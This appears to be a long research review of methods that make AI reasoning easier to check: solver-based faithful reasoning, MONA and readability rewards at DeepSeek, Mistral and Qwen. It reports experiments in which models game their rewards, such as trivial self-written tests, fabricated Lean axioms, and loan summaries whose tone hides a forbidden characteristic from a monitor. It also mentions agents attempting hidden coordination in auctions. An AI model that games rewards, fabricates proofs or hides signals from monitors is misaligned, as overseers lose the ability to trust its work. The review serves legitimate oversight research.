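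To determine whether a pear would sink in water, the model gives the density of each and writes a rule in Datalog, a logic programming language. The Datalog interpreter compares the two densities. The team used a planning language for household robot tasks and a small set of kinship rules for questions about family relationships.

With Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, the method was more accurate than chain of thought on nine of ten test sets. It raised accuracy from 63.3% to 72.3% on GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school word problems, and from 59.9% to 81.6% on questions about dates. On the tenth set, StrategyQA, it lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 63.0%, slightly below the 63.9% that Codex scored without reasoning. When the team sampled 40 attempts and took the most common answer, the gain on GSM8K shrank to 2 percentage points and the loss on StrategyQA grew to 14.6.

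The team looked at StrategyQA questions that chain of thought got right and their method got wrong. Syntax errors caused 29% of the failures, probably because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. A better-trained model could avoid these errors. But many StrategyQA questions are difficult because they require obscure facts, and a solver can't supply facts the model doesn't know.

The gains came largely from exact calculation. When Lyu and colleagues kept the same format but had Codex state the answer itself, accuracy fell by 50.8 points on GSM8K, 22.9 on dates and 19.4 on family relationships. It rose by 2.9 on the robot tasks, where the answer is little more than a list of the planned steps. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) similarly reports that models did better on average when they wrote a formal plan and passed it to a solver than when they worked through the calculation in text.

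A developer could let its models run code purely to get better answers. Lyu and colleagues distinguish their aim, interpretability, from that of two other groups who had models write Python programs at about the same time to improve performance. Code execution in a product is therefore weak evidence that the developer wanted faithful reasoning, and no evidence that it accepted lower accuracy to get it.

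The method can take little compute, since it can run with a single model call followed by a program. But someone has to choose a formal language for each kind of task and write seven to ten worked examples, and many questions have no natural translation into code. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that a small translation error can ruin the result, that translation can lose information needed for the answer, and that the solver's search can grow exponentially with the problem's difficulty.

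### What "by construction" guarantees

Selection–inference guarantees that each selected statement comes from the context or an earlier inference, but not that each inference follows from the selected statements. Creswell and Shanahan acknowledge this. They define faithful reasoning by its logical validity, which is a different standard from whether the text shows why the model answered as it did.

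In one of the 2022 examples, the context describes two white rhinos and a green one, and the question asks for the colour of another rhino, Julius. The system selected the green rhino and concluded that Julius was green. The chain accurately records which fact the system used, which tells a reader more than a bare answer would, but it doesn't show why the system passed over the two white rhinos. A selection module with a hidden bias towards an answer could pick the facts that lead to it, and the rest of the chain would still look sound.

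In the solver design, the guarantee covers the step from the program to the answer. It holds even if the program is wrong, because a reader can still see which calculation produced the result. But in the main experiments nothing forces the English comments to match the code, so someone who reads only the comments may be misled. The model also supplies facts from memory, such as the density of a pear, and its choice of facts could be biased towards an answer it was already likely to give. Lyu and colleagues describe the translation stage as "still opaque". *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar design, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the problem is formulated correctly.

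Human raters checked the reasoning chains behind correct answers in Lyu and colleagues' experiments. They judged more than 90% of the chains fully correct on arithmetic, sports and robot tasks, but only 66.7% on StrategyQA. They rejected a few chains by mistake. In one real failure, the model derived the correct answer, that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, from a nonsensical chain stating that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India.

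More recently, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested translation in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, using 303 logic problems and two reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate each problem into Lean, a formal language whose software checks proofs, and then prove or disprove the conclusion. Lean can confirm that a proof follows from its axioms (its starting assumptions), but it can't check whether those axioms match the original English.

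When the models translated and proved in one pass, the researchers found no sign of systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof. Among outputs that Lean accepted, splitting the work into a translation stage and a proof stage lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points, depending on the model and dataset. The split also led GPT-5 to add axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite an instruction to leave the translation alone. In most of the cases the researchers analysed, the model assumed the conclusion.

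In one problem, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs the unstated fact that Tokyo hosted those games. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, couldn't complete the proof, and added the conclusion as an axiom, though it still gave "uncertain" as its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated "in Tokyo" as "at the last Olympics", which made the premise identical to the conclusion. Comparing the two stages exposes GPT-5's addition but not DeepSeek-R1's mistranslation, which the researchers' judge model also missed.

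A stricter pipeline could stop a model from changing its axioms, but it would not fix translation errors. Kim and colleagues suspect that their own set-up encouraged fabrication because the proof stage could not send a bad translation back. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by relaxing the formal constraints and looking for the point where the chain of reasoning breaks.

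### How far the old numbers apply to reasoning models

Most of the newer studies test ordinary chains of thought, without decomposition or a solver. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that reasoning models are more faithful than other models but far from perfect. More training may not make them more faithful. *RFEval* reports that reinforcement learning can reduce faithfulness, apparently because it rewards a correct answer even when the reasoning is incoherent.

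Faithfulness scores are also hard to compare between papers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged a hint in 74.8% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, while a 2025 study reported 39%. The likely reasons for the higher figure are more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement, and possible changes to the model. Radhakrishnan and colleagues applied the same tests to all three methods on one model, so their ranking of the methods is more informative than their individual scores.

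The 4.2-point loss probably doesn't carry over to current frontier models, because the 2023 questions, like the grade-school word problems, are now too easy to show much difference. A current model's answers might also depend on its reasoning less often when it barely needs that reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* found the most faithful reasoning on two sets of questions that the model may have struggled to answer without it. On hard problems, where a model needs its chain of thought, ordinary reasoning may already be fairly faithful, and decomposition would then improve faithfulness less.

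Separate contexts could also reduce accuracy more on hard problems. A large programming task is difficult to divide into parts that make sense alone, and the losses Kim and colleagues measured suggest that splitting up the work can still hurt reasoning models' performance, although their pipeline was quite different from factored decomposition. If each copy of a reasoning model thinks at length before answering its subquestion, an overseer has to ask whether that thinking is faithful too.

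## Experiments on myopic training with an overseer's approval

Checkability training and decomposition give an overseer better text to read, while MONA changes which rewards the training algorithm credits to each action. MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model takes several steps to earn high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues count a hack as multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary for the high reward.

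For example, a coding agent might write very easy tests for its own program and then write a poor program that passes them. The tests are correct, so an overseer who checks only their correctness finds nothing wrong. Developers usually change the reward once they notice a hack, but MONA is meant to prevent hacks that nobody notices.

### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea goes back to 2014, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly its overseer would rate each action if the overseer considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In chess, it would play the move its overseer thinks is best, even if a stronger move exists. Christiano accepted that this limits the agent, because it acts only on ideas that look good both to it and to the overseer. He expected such an agent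 to have most of the benefits of one that pursues a goal directly, and to cope better with small mistakes in how people specify what they want.

The idea then spread mostly through conversations and blog posts, often under the name "process-based supervision". *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a post from the research organisation Ought, credited most of its ideas to Christiano and another researcher, Jonathan Uesato. It argued for pushing towards process-based training early, while it was still unclear whether the most powerful systems would learn mainly from process or from outcomes. *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* discusses a version that the writer Holden Karnofsky got mainly from Christiano, and a note added in January 2025 identifies that version with MONA. The DeepMind team gave the idea a formal objective and tested it.

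### The two objectives

Suppose an agent is in state $s_i$ and can take various actions $a$. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA favour the action that maximises, respectively:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:}\quad & r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]\\
\text{MONA:}\quad & r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first line, $r$ is the reward for a step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the second line, $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward and $r^{A}$ is the overseer's approval, a forecast the overseer must make without seeing the action's outcome.

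The change to the training code is small. The agent still carries out whole tasks, but the code then splits each attempt into single steps, adds the approval scores, and trains on each step as if it were a complete task.

Some made-up numbers show the effect on the test-writing agent. The first score combines immediate reward and approval, and the discount is 1.

| First step | Score for the tests | Later reward for the code | Total compared by ordinary training | Score compared by MONA |
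|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest tests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Easy tests | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.3 |

Ordinary training favors the easy tests by 0.1, because the later reward for passing them more than makes up for their low score. MONA favors the honest tests by 0.5. It still trains the agent to write code in the second step, so the 0.4 can rise as the agent gets better at passing honest tests.

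A steeper discount could also remove this particular hack. The two totals are equal when $0.8+0.4\gamma=0.3+\gamma$, so any discount factor below about 0.83 would favour honest tests. But if passing the easy tests earned 2.0 instead of 1.0, the factor would have to be below about 0.31. A developer who didn't know about the hack couldn't choose the right value. Under MONA, the size of the later reward doesn't affect the first step.

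### Where the accuracy cost comes from

The same calculation penalises good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Suppose a coding agent can either start by reorganising a program or patch it directly. The reorganisation looks pointless to the overseer, who scores it 0.2, but it leads to a much better program and a later reward of 1.5. The patch scores 0.6 now and leads to a later reward of 0.7. Ordinary training favours the reorganisation, by 1.7 to 1.3. MONA favours the patch, by 0.6 to 0.2, so the user gets a worse program even though neither plan was a hack.

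Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have found it difficult or impossible to learn Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in its Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players and looked like a blunder until the game was over. Go has an exact definition of winning, so a developer using MONA would lose the move and gain no protection.

The size of the loss depends on how well the overseer can predict the future. The paper proves that if the approval score equals the future reward an optimal player would earn, MONA produces an optimal agent and loses nothing. If the score equals the future reward a human expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert, and can do better because it picks the best action at each step, assuming the expert will play the rest. Both proofs assume accurate scores and perfect training, neither of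 which is available in practice.

The safety argument also has limits. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA's objective gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but the agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer, so MONA cannot prevent single-step hacks such as flattering a user. The proof also does not rule out long-term scheming from sources other than the reward. For example, an agent may have picked up its own goals during training and choose a step that commits it to pursuing them later. In their post about the paper, Farquhar and colleagues treat this as a reasonable concern and attribute it largely to Richard Ngo, who criticised myopic training in 2020.

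### Writing tests and code

The first experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller commercial models at the time. In the first step, the agent read a short Python problem and wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A fixed copy of the same model rated the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how well they covered the problem. In the second step, the agent wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed. The team measured true performance with 10 to 20 tests per problem that the agent never trained on. They used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times.

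After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it settled on programs that return a constant. Its reward in training was high, but it did badly on the separate tests. The MONA agent wrote a program that actually sorted the list. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on the separate tests, which are the relevant measure of accuracy here.

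The result depends on several features of the set-up:

- **The ratings did not favour good tests.** Because the rater ignored coverage, ten copies of an easy test could score as well as ten varied ones. The real agent therefore lacked the 0.8-to-0.3 preference for honest tests in the made-up example. MONA removed the later reward that drew the ordinary agent to easy tests, and the model's existing habits evidently did the rest.
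- **The team handicapped the model.** Gemini was already so good at these problems that training could not improve it, so the prompt told it that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution. Without that prompt, ordinary training still produced the hack, while MONA taught the agent nothing new. The improvement under MONA may therefore be largely the recovery of a skill the model already had.
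- **A separate penalty discouraged a single-step hack.** The agent could have written a program that simply listed the expected answer to each test, and in some cases it did. This made the program long, and the reward included a penalty for length.

### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model assessed invented loan applications and was supposed to ignore one personal characteristic. It first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any mention or hint of the characteristic. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary. The team built the data so that the forbidden characteristic always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A decision scored 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't, so a model that ignored the characteristic could average at most 0.4.

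Across five runs, ordinary training produced an agent that scored close to the maximum and almost never triggered the monitor. The agent described the same finances more warmly or more critically depending on the characteristic, then based its decision on the summary's tone. Changing only the characteristic made its score fall sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and the same change made almost no difference to its score.

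MONA lowered accuracy on the rewarded label by nearly 30 percentage points, a larger drop than checkability training caused in OpenAI's experiment. But the designers didn't want the extra accuracy, because the agent could gain it only by using information they had told it to ignore. A developer who looked only at the training score might reject the method even though it worked as intended.

In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score and so rewarded the agent for mentioning the characteristic. The agent still hid it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was reluctant to mention the characteristic before this training began. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to pass itself hidden signals, but it doesn't show that the monitor caused the hiding.

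### Camera Dropbox

The third environment is a grid of 16 squares with an agent, two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box entering the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes in, so it can earn 2 by first using a box to block the camera. The true score gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second, which makes the hack worth 0. Each step also subtracts 0.01 points, and the task ends after at most 50 steps.

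This environment is simple enough that the team could vary the two parts of MONA separately. They calculated approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, then added random noise to imitate a less perceptive overseer. They also varied the number of steps over which training optimized reward, from one step (MONA) to the whole task (ordinary reinforcement learning).

With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. As the horizon grew, it became more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent did the intended task less reliably at a horizon of one step, and longer horizons improved its performance. Even with very noisy approval, it performed well at some horizons without the hack. When the team made the camera harder to block, so that the hack took more steps, longer horizons became safe. A developer facing an unknown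 hack would not know how long a horizon was safe and would have to choose one cautiously.

Lengthening an agent's horizon can lower its reward. In a small decision problem constructed in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

Without approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. The agent therefore relied on approval for much of its competence, while the short horizon protected against hacking. Very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval.

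The team also used MONA to train a neural network that initially hacked every time. The network stopped hacking and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch required. An agent might avoid a hack merely because it never finds it, but this one already knew the hack and dropped it when training stopped rewarding it.

### Separating step scores from credit for later rewards

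MONA combines process feedback, which scores each step, with a rule that later rewards never count toward earlier steps. The two are easy to confuse, but a developer can use either without the other. Other researchers have tried scoring mathematics step by step, which does not by itself stop later rewards from counting toward earlier steps.

In the main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues gave both agents the same feedback, including the ratings of the tests and the monitor's penalty. The agents differed only in whether later rewards were credited to earlier steps. The ordinary agents still hacked the reward, so scoring the first step was not enough to stop a larger later reward from influencing it.

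Cutting off later rewards was not enough either. In a variation on the loan task, the team gave each summary to a frozen copy of the original model, let that copy make the decision, and used the result as the approval score instead of judging whether the summary looked good. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone steered the frozen copy, and the hidden signal returned.

| How the first step gets its score | Does later reward flow back? | Result |
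|---|---|---|
| Judgement of the step itself | Yes | Multi-step hacking in the test-writing and loan tasks |
| Judgement of the step itself | No | No multi-step hack in either task |
| Outcome when a frozen model finishes the task | No | Hacking returned in the loan task |

The frozen copy also showed how the original loan hack developed. Early in ordinary training, when the frozen copy read the agent's summaries, its decisions were nearly as profitable as the agent's, so the agent was mostly exploiting how the base model already responded to tone. Later, the agent's decisions were considerably more profitable than the frozen copy's because the agent had learned to coordinate its two steps. By the paper's definition, the hack became clearly multi-step only then.

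Approval can depend on outcomes to different degrees. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer approves an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally. Their main language-model experiments used a looser version, in which the overseer predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on. An overseer could also delegate the forecast to a prediction market, but traders who spotted the hidden signal in a loan summary would bet on a high score rather than object to the signal. At the other extreme, the overseer watches the whole task and assigns the same credit as ordinary reinforcement learning, which removes the safety benefit entirely. The researchers expect observed reward to rise and safety to fall as approval depends more on outcomes, and they left measuring this trade-off in a realistic setting to others.

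These distinctions affect what would count as adoption. A training report that mentions scores for individual steps doesn't show that the developer used MONA, because the report would also have to specify that later rewards aren't used to reinforce earlier steps. A developer that trains a chatbot on human ratings of single replies already satisfies much of MONA's objective without trying to. This is little evidence that the developer would accept a loss in performance, because training on single replies involves no multi-step task on which performance could fall.

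### A reproduction, and approval that a model has to learn

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026), an independent researcher, used the same grid to study what happens when approval comes from a trained model. Heath first checked the original contrast using result files that DeepMind had released, in which the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath did not retrain the agents for this check, but did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which uses no neural network.

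For the new experiment, Heath trained two simple classifiers on moments sampled from the task. One estimated the probability that the agent would end up behaving as intended, and the other the probability that it would end up hacking. The approval score was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time and did neither in the remaining cases, about 88%.

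| Agent | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, released results | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, released results | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0% | 11.9% |

The drop from 99.9% to 11.9% is probably due largely to the short training, so it is a poor measure of how much accuracy is lost to learned approval itself. The best run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most of Heath's results come from a single run of each configuration. The short training also makes the absence of hacking weak evidence that the method prevents it. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, and that longer training might produce either competence or hacking.

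Training the second classifier also requires knowing which past attempts were hacks. A program can label them on a small grid, but in the situations MONA is meant for, the overseer can't reliably recognise a hack. A developer would therefore need another way to build the approval model.

### The cost nobody has measured

The main gap in the evidence is how much accuracy MONA loses on ordinary tasks. Farquhar and colleagues chose all three environments because an agent could hack them, and a method that prevents hacking can easily improve true performance there. On a task with a reliable reward, MONA lacks this advantage, and the overseer's limited foresight can only hurt or make no difference. For example, an agent fixing a bug in a large program might have to spend many steps on investigations that look unpromising to the overseer. Neither the original experiments nor Heath's show how many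 more bugs the agent would fix with ordinary training than with MONA.

In an environment the team later abandoned, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The team expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at a very low price. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including hiding information in their bids, but settled on competing normally, as they did under MONA. This suggests that the choice of task matters, because ordinary training may not produce a multi-step hack for MONA to prevent even when the task permits one.

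A reader of the team's post asked for results on tasks that had not been selected for being hackable. Farquhar and colleagues replied that they wanted these too. They had tried more realistic settings at the start but found it very hard to get any multi-step reinforcement learning to work on language models. By the time of the reply, the core team had moved on to other projects, though they expected that such experiments had become easier.

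A useful test would train two copies of a current model on long programming tasks, with the same step scores and the same amount of compute. For only one copy, rewards from later steps would also count toward earlier steps. Both copies would then be compared on thorough tests that neither had seen. The tasks would need to be much longer than the two-step tasks in the original language-model experiments. If an agent takes hundreds of actions, its overseer has to make hundreds of forecasts, and the errors could add up or largely cancel out.

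The effort needed to provide approval is also unknown. In the published experiments, approval came from a language model or a formula, not from people. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that for important decisions it could involve a forecasting exercise or even a research project, which would be a heavy development tax in Leike's terms. Developers could reduce the number of forecasts by making each step larger, but MONA offers no protection within a step. The paper defines a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so a model that reasons for an hour and then gives one answer has taken a single step.

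Another reader of the post asked whether an AI overseer could simply choose the actions itself. Farquhar and colleagues answered that true performance rose during training in both language-model tasks, so the agent had improved on the model it started from. In the loan task, that starting model also did the monitoring. In the test-writing task, the comparison is less informative because the prompt had handicapped the agent but not the rater. They did not run the overseer itself as an agent, which would have shown how much MONA's training adds.

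## Readability rewards in the training reports of open-weight developers

Few companies describe their training in enough detail to show whether they gave up accuracy for readable reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, is the clearest exception. In January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained partly with a reward for keeping its chain of thought in one language. The accompanying report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the formula for this reward and acknowledges that using it slightly lowers performance.

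### Why the reasoning mixed languages

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for separating the reasoning from the answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not reward any particular way of reasoning because it suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit the model. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

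The reasoning was hard to read, though, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek says this may be because V3-Base had learned mostly from English and Chinese text. The reward did not discourage switching.

Other reasoning models also mix languages, as R1-Zero did. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that they do so mainly in their reasoning and tend to answer in the language of the question. They also mix languages more on harder problems, so an overseer would find their reasoning least readable where checking it is most useful.

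### How the reward works

For R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, readable reasoning. It then ran reinforcement learning with an extra term:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words of the chain of thought in the target language}}{\text{all words of the chain of thought}}$$

If the target language is English and 150 of a chain's 200 words are English, the term is 0.75. DeepSeek adds it directly to the rest of the reward. If a correct answer earns 1 point and the format reward is left out, a correct answer with this chain earns 1.75, a correct answer reasoned entirely in English earns 2, and a wrong answer reasoned entirely in English earns 1. With these numbers, a correct answer never earns less than a wrong one, unlike in OpenAI's checkability experiment.

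The training algorithm compares 16 attempts at each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all 16 are correct, they have equal accuracy scores, so the language reward can determine which ones the algorithm reinforces. The pressure to use one language may therefore be strongest on problems the model already solves, which would help keep the loss of accuracy small.

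DeepSeek's second round of reinforcement learning kept the language term and added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek scored only the final summary for helpfulness, to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but scored both the reasoning and the summary for harmlessness. The harmlessness score and the language term both put direct training pressure on the chain of thought, which the rule against supervising it aims to avoid.

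### What the ablation measured

DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward by training a model with and without it. The model had 7 billion parameters, far fewer than R1, but it had learned from the same starting examples as R1 and also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version published in *Nature*, plots the results over about 5,000 training steps.

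The model's language consistency stayed stable with the reward, but without it the model gradually used more words from other languages. Accuracy on AIME was comparable in both cases, but the model trained with the reward did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

DeepSeek gives no number for that loss. The coding graph's axis runs only from 38% to 50%, so the gap can't be much more than 12 percentage points, and DeepSeek calls it "slight", so it is probably far smaller. The axis for language consistency starts at 86%, so even without the reward, at least about six in seven words stayed in the target language. The ablation therefore measures the accuracy lost by correcting fairly mild language mixing in a small model.

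DeepSeek kept the reward despite the loss because it made the output more readable and matched human preferences. It seems to have disclosed the loss in its original January report, because *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the admission under what appear to be that report's section numbers.

The cost for R1 itself is unknown. Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't settle it, because the results go in both directions:

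| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after its first reinforcement learning stage | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics olympiad | 88.1% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0% | 63.5% | 65.9% |

R1 and R1-Zero differ in much more than the language reward. R1 started from different examples, received further training on general tasks, and used about 41,000 GPU hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek attributes R1's weaker reasoning early in training to the small number of starting examples. If learning from readable examples also limited the final model, the ablation would not show it, because both versions it compared had started from the same examples.

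It isn't obvious that reasoning in one language should lower accuracy. *Logic-RL* (2025) found that mixed-language responses earned lower rewards and concluded that mixing harms reasoning. But models mix more on hard problems, so difficulty could explain both the mixing and the errors. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) studied more than 80,000 chains of thought and found that correct answers were associated with accurate switching and a more even mix of languages, and wrong answers with dense switching. If some switching helps, a reward that penalises all of it would remove some useful reasoning along with the unhelpful switching, so a small net loss in accuracy would be unsurprising.

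### What one language does for an overseer

The language reward counts words and does not test whether statements are true. The sneaky prover's misleading solution about Shawna's father would have earned the full score because it was entirely in English. The reward also does not test faithfulness. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats faithfulness as a separate property from consistency across languages.

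An all-English chain of thought is easier to follow for someone who reads only English. But an overseer could get much of that benefit by translating a mixed-language chain, and a monitoring model that knows both languages might not need a translation. DeepSeek's ablation measured language consistency and accuracy, but it didn't measure whether anyone caught more errors.

A model can also satisfy a language reward without reasoning clearly in that language. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes this in M-Thinker, a research model trained with a pass-or-fail language check and a reward from a stronger judge model. M-Thinker often reasoned partly in English and Chinese but used enough of the required language to pass the check. One example in the paper mixes Thai fragments with broken mathematics. DeepSeek's word count would score such mixed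 text lower, but it could still reward meaningless filler in the right language.

*Think Natively* (2025), which introduced M-Thinker, reports that M-Thinker gave correct answers in the right language more often than its starting models gave correct answers in any language. This is weaker evidence than it had seemed that the trade-off was disappearing. Because the comparison is with the models before this training, it doesn't show that the language reward didn't reduce accuracy.

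R1 is good evidence that a developer knowingly accepted a small loss of accuracy in a released model, but much weaker evidence that a developer would do so for oversight. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* gives the same practical motive as DeepSeek does, that mixed languages made the outputs hard to decipher. Readable reasoning makes the product better for anyone who reads it, so the commercial benefit may have outweighed the lost accuracy. The legibility tax in OpenAI's experiment was about 20 points, and R1 is little evidence of whether a company would accept a loss that large. DeepSeek's use of a readability reward in production is well documented, but the reward involves no weaker verifier and is only loosely related to checkability training.

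### Why DeepSeek rejected process reward models

DeepSeek also tried a method much closer to oversight and abandoned it. This was process supervision with a trained model, called a process reward model, as the grader. DeepSeek considered it a reasonable way to guide reasoning, but gives three reasons for dropping it early in R1's development:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
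- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be unsatisfactory, and labelling by people doesn't scale.
- The trained model learns to exploit the model that scores it. Retraining the scorer takes more computing and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers or guiding a search, but judged that in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was too small to justify the extra computation. It published no scores from the failed attempts, so outsiders can't tell how close they came to working. DeepSeek also cautioned that its failures don't prove the approach can't work.

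DeepSeek's own results give some support to the worry about exploitation. When it trained against a model that scored helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. It therefore limited rewards based on human preferences to the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second round. The helpfulness model judged final summaries rather than steps, so the result shows a general weakness of learned rewards, not one specific to process supervision. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models altogether, whether they scored final outputs or steps.

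DeepSeek was looking for a way to improve reasoning, and none of its three reasons was that process supervision makes a model easier to oversee but reduces its accuracy too much. It objected to step scores because they were unreliable and took a lot of resources to produce. MONA would face a similar problem if a trained model supplied the approval scores, since a developer would need a judge that stayed reliable during long training.

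### Similar practices at other developers

Mistral, a French developer, used a language reward to train Magistral, its first family of reasoning models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that early versions wrote coherent text that mixed English, Chinese and Russian, which Mistral thought users would dislike. Mistral translated a tenth of its English training problems into six other languages, then gave a bonus of 0.1 when a classifier found that the problem, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. By comparison, the right format earned 0.1, and a correct answer added 0.9.

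Mistral says performance on reasoning tasks held up, but its published ablations test other choices, such as batch size, and not the language bonus. Magistral Medium solved 73.6% of AIME 2024 problems in English but between 63.7% and 69.3% in the other six languages. Mistral suggests this gap may result from restricting the language of reasoning. However, the model Magistral Medium was trained from had a roughly similar gap, so the restriction may have added little.

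Another experiment in the same report suggests how much accuracy Mistral would give up for faster training. Giving partial credit to programs that passed some of their tests sped up training, because Mistral had to discard only a third as much data. But it also lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 2%, and Mistral did not adopt it.

Mistral instructs Magistral to think casually, as if on scratch paper, and then write a summary containing all the critical steps. Kirchner and colleagues proposed a similar separation between free reasoning and a readable proof. But the reward Mistral describes for the summary covers its format, final answer and language, not whether a reader could use it to find a mistake.

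Alibaba's Qwen team filtered training examples instead of changing the reward. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it removed responses with inappropriate language mixing from the data that introduced the model to long reasoning. It also removed responses that reached wrong answers, relied on obvious guesswork, or had summaries that didn't match the reasoning. The filters for guesswork and mismatched summaries are closer to what an overseer needs than consistent language is. But they shaped only the starting point, and later reinforcement learning could weaken the habits they encouraged.

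A readability reward can also hide reasoning. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty on words such as "wait" and "hmm" in a model meant to answer without a long chain of thought, which lowered the reward even for correct answers. On mathematics problems, responses averaged 0.6 of these words in the released model's training run and 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The developers exempted the separate thinking model's work on mathematics and reasoning, so they were using the penalty to tidy answers rather than to make reasoning easier to check.

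### Whether the practice lasted

DeepSeek was still using the language reward almost a year after R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), published in December, lists it with a reward for correct outcomes and a penalty for length, and applies all three to reasoning and to agent tasks, in which the model uses tools. The model never picks very unlikely words when it generates training attempts, and DeepSeek found that applying the same restriction when updating the weights helped preserve language consistency. The report doesn't give a new estimate of how much the language reward reduces performance.

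The evidence is less clear for DeepSeek-V4, which DeepSeek (2026) released on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) mentions length penalties but not the language reward in its account of post-training. It also says that distillation, in which one model learns to imitate several specialists, replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage where V3.2 had used that reward. DeepSeek trained the specialists with a process adapted from V3.2's, so the language reward may have been used there, but its status in V4 is best classed as unknown.

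For V4, DeepSeek changed how it grades work that a simple program can't check. The model being trained also judges the work against written criteria, and DeepSeek trains its judging along with its other abilities. This may produce better scores than the separate reward models DeepSeek used for R1. But, like the full-size verifier in OpenAI's experiment, it doesn't specifically reward writing that a weaker reader can follow.

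V4's most intensive reasoning mode also includes an instruction to break the problem down thoroughly and write out every intermediate step. DeepSeek presents this mode as a way to get the most out of the model's reasoning. The instruction resembles question decomposition in a single context, the version of decomposition that barely reduced accuracy.

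## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about using these methods

DeepSeek and Mistral published the components of their reward functions, so outsiders can see which ones concerned readability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish nothing comparable for their main models, so outsiders have to infer from documents written for other purposes whether these companies use any of the four methods.

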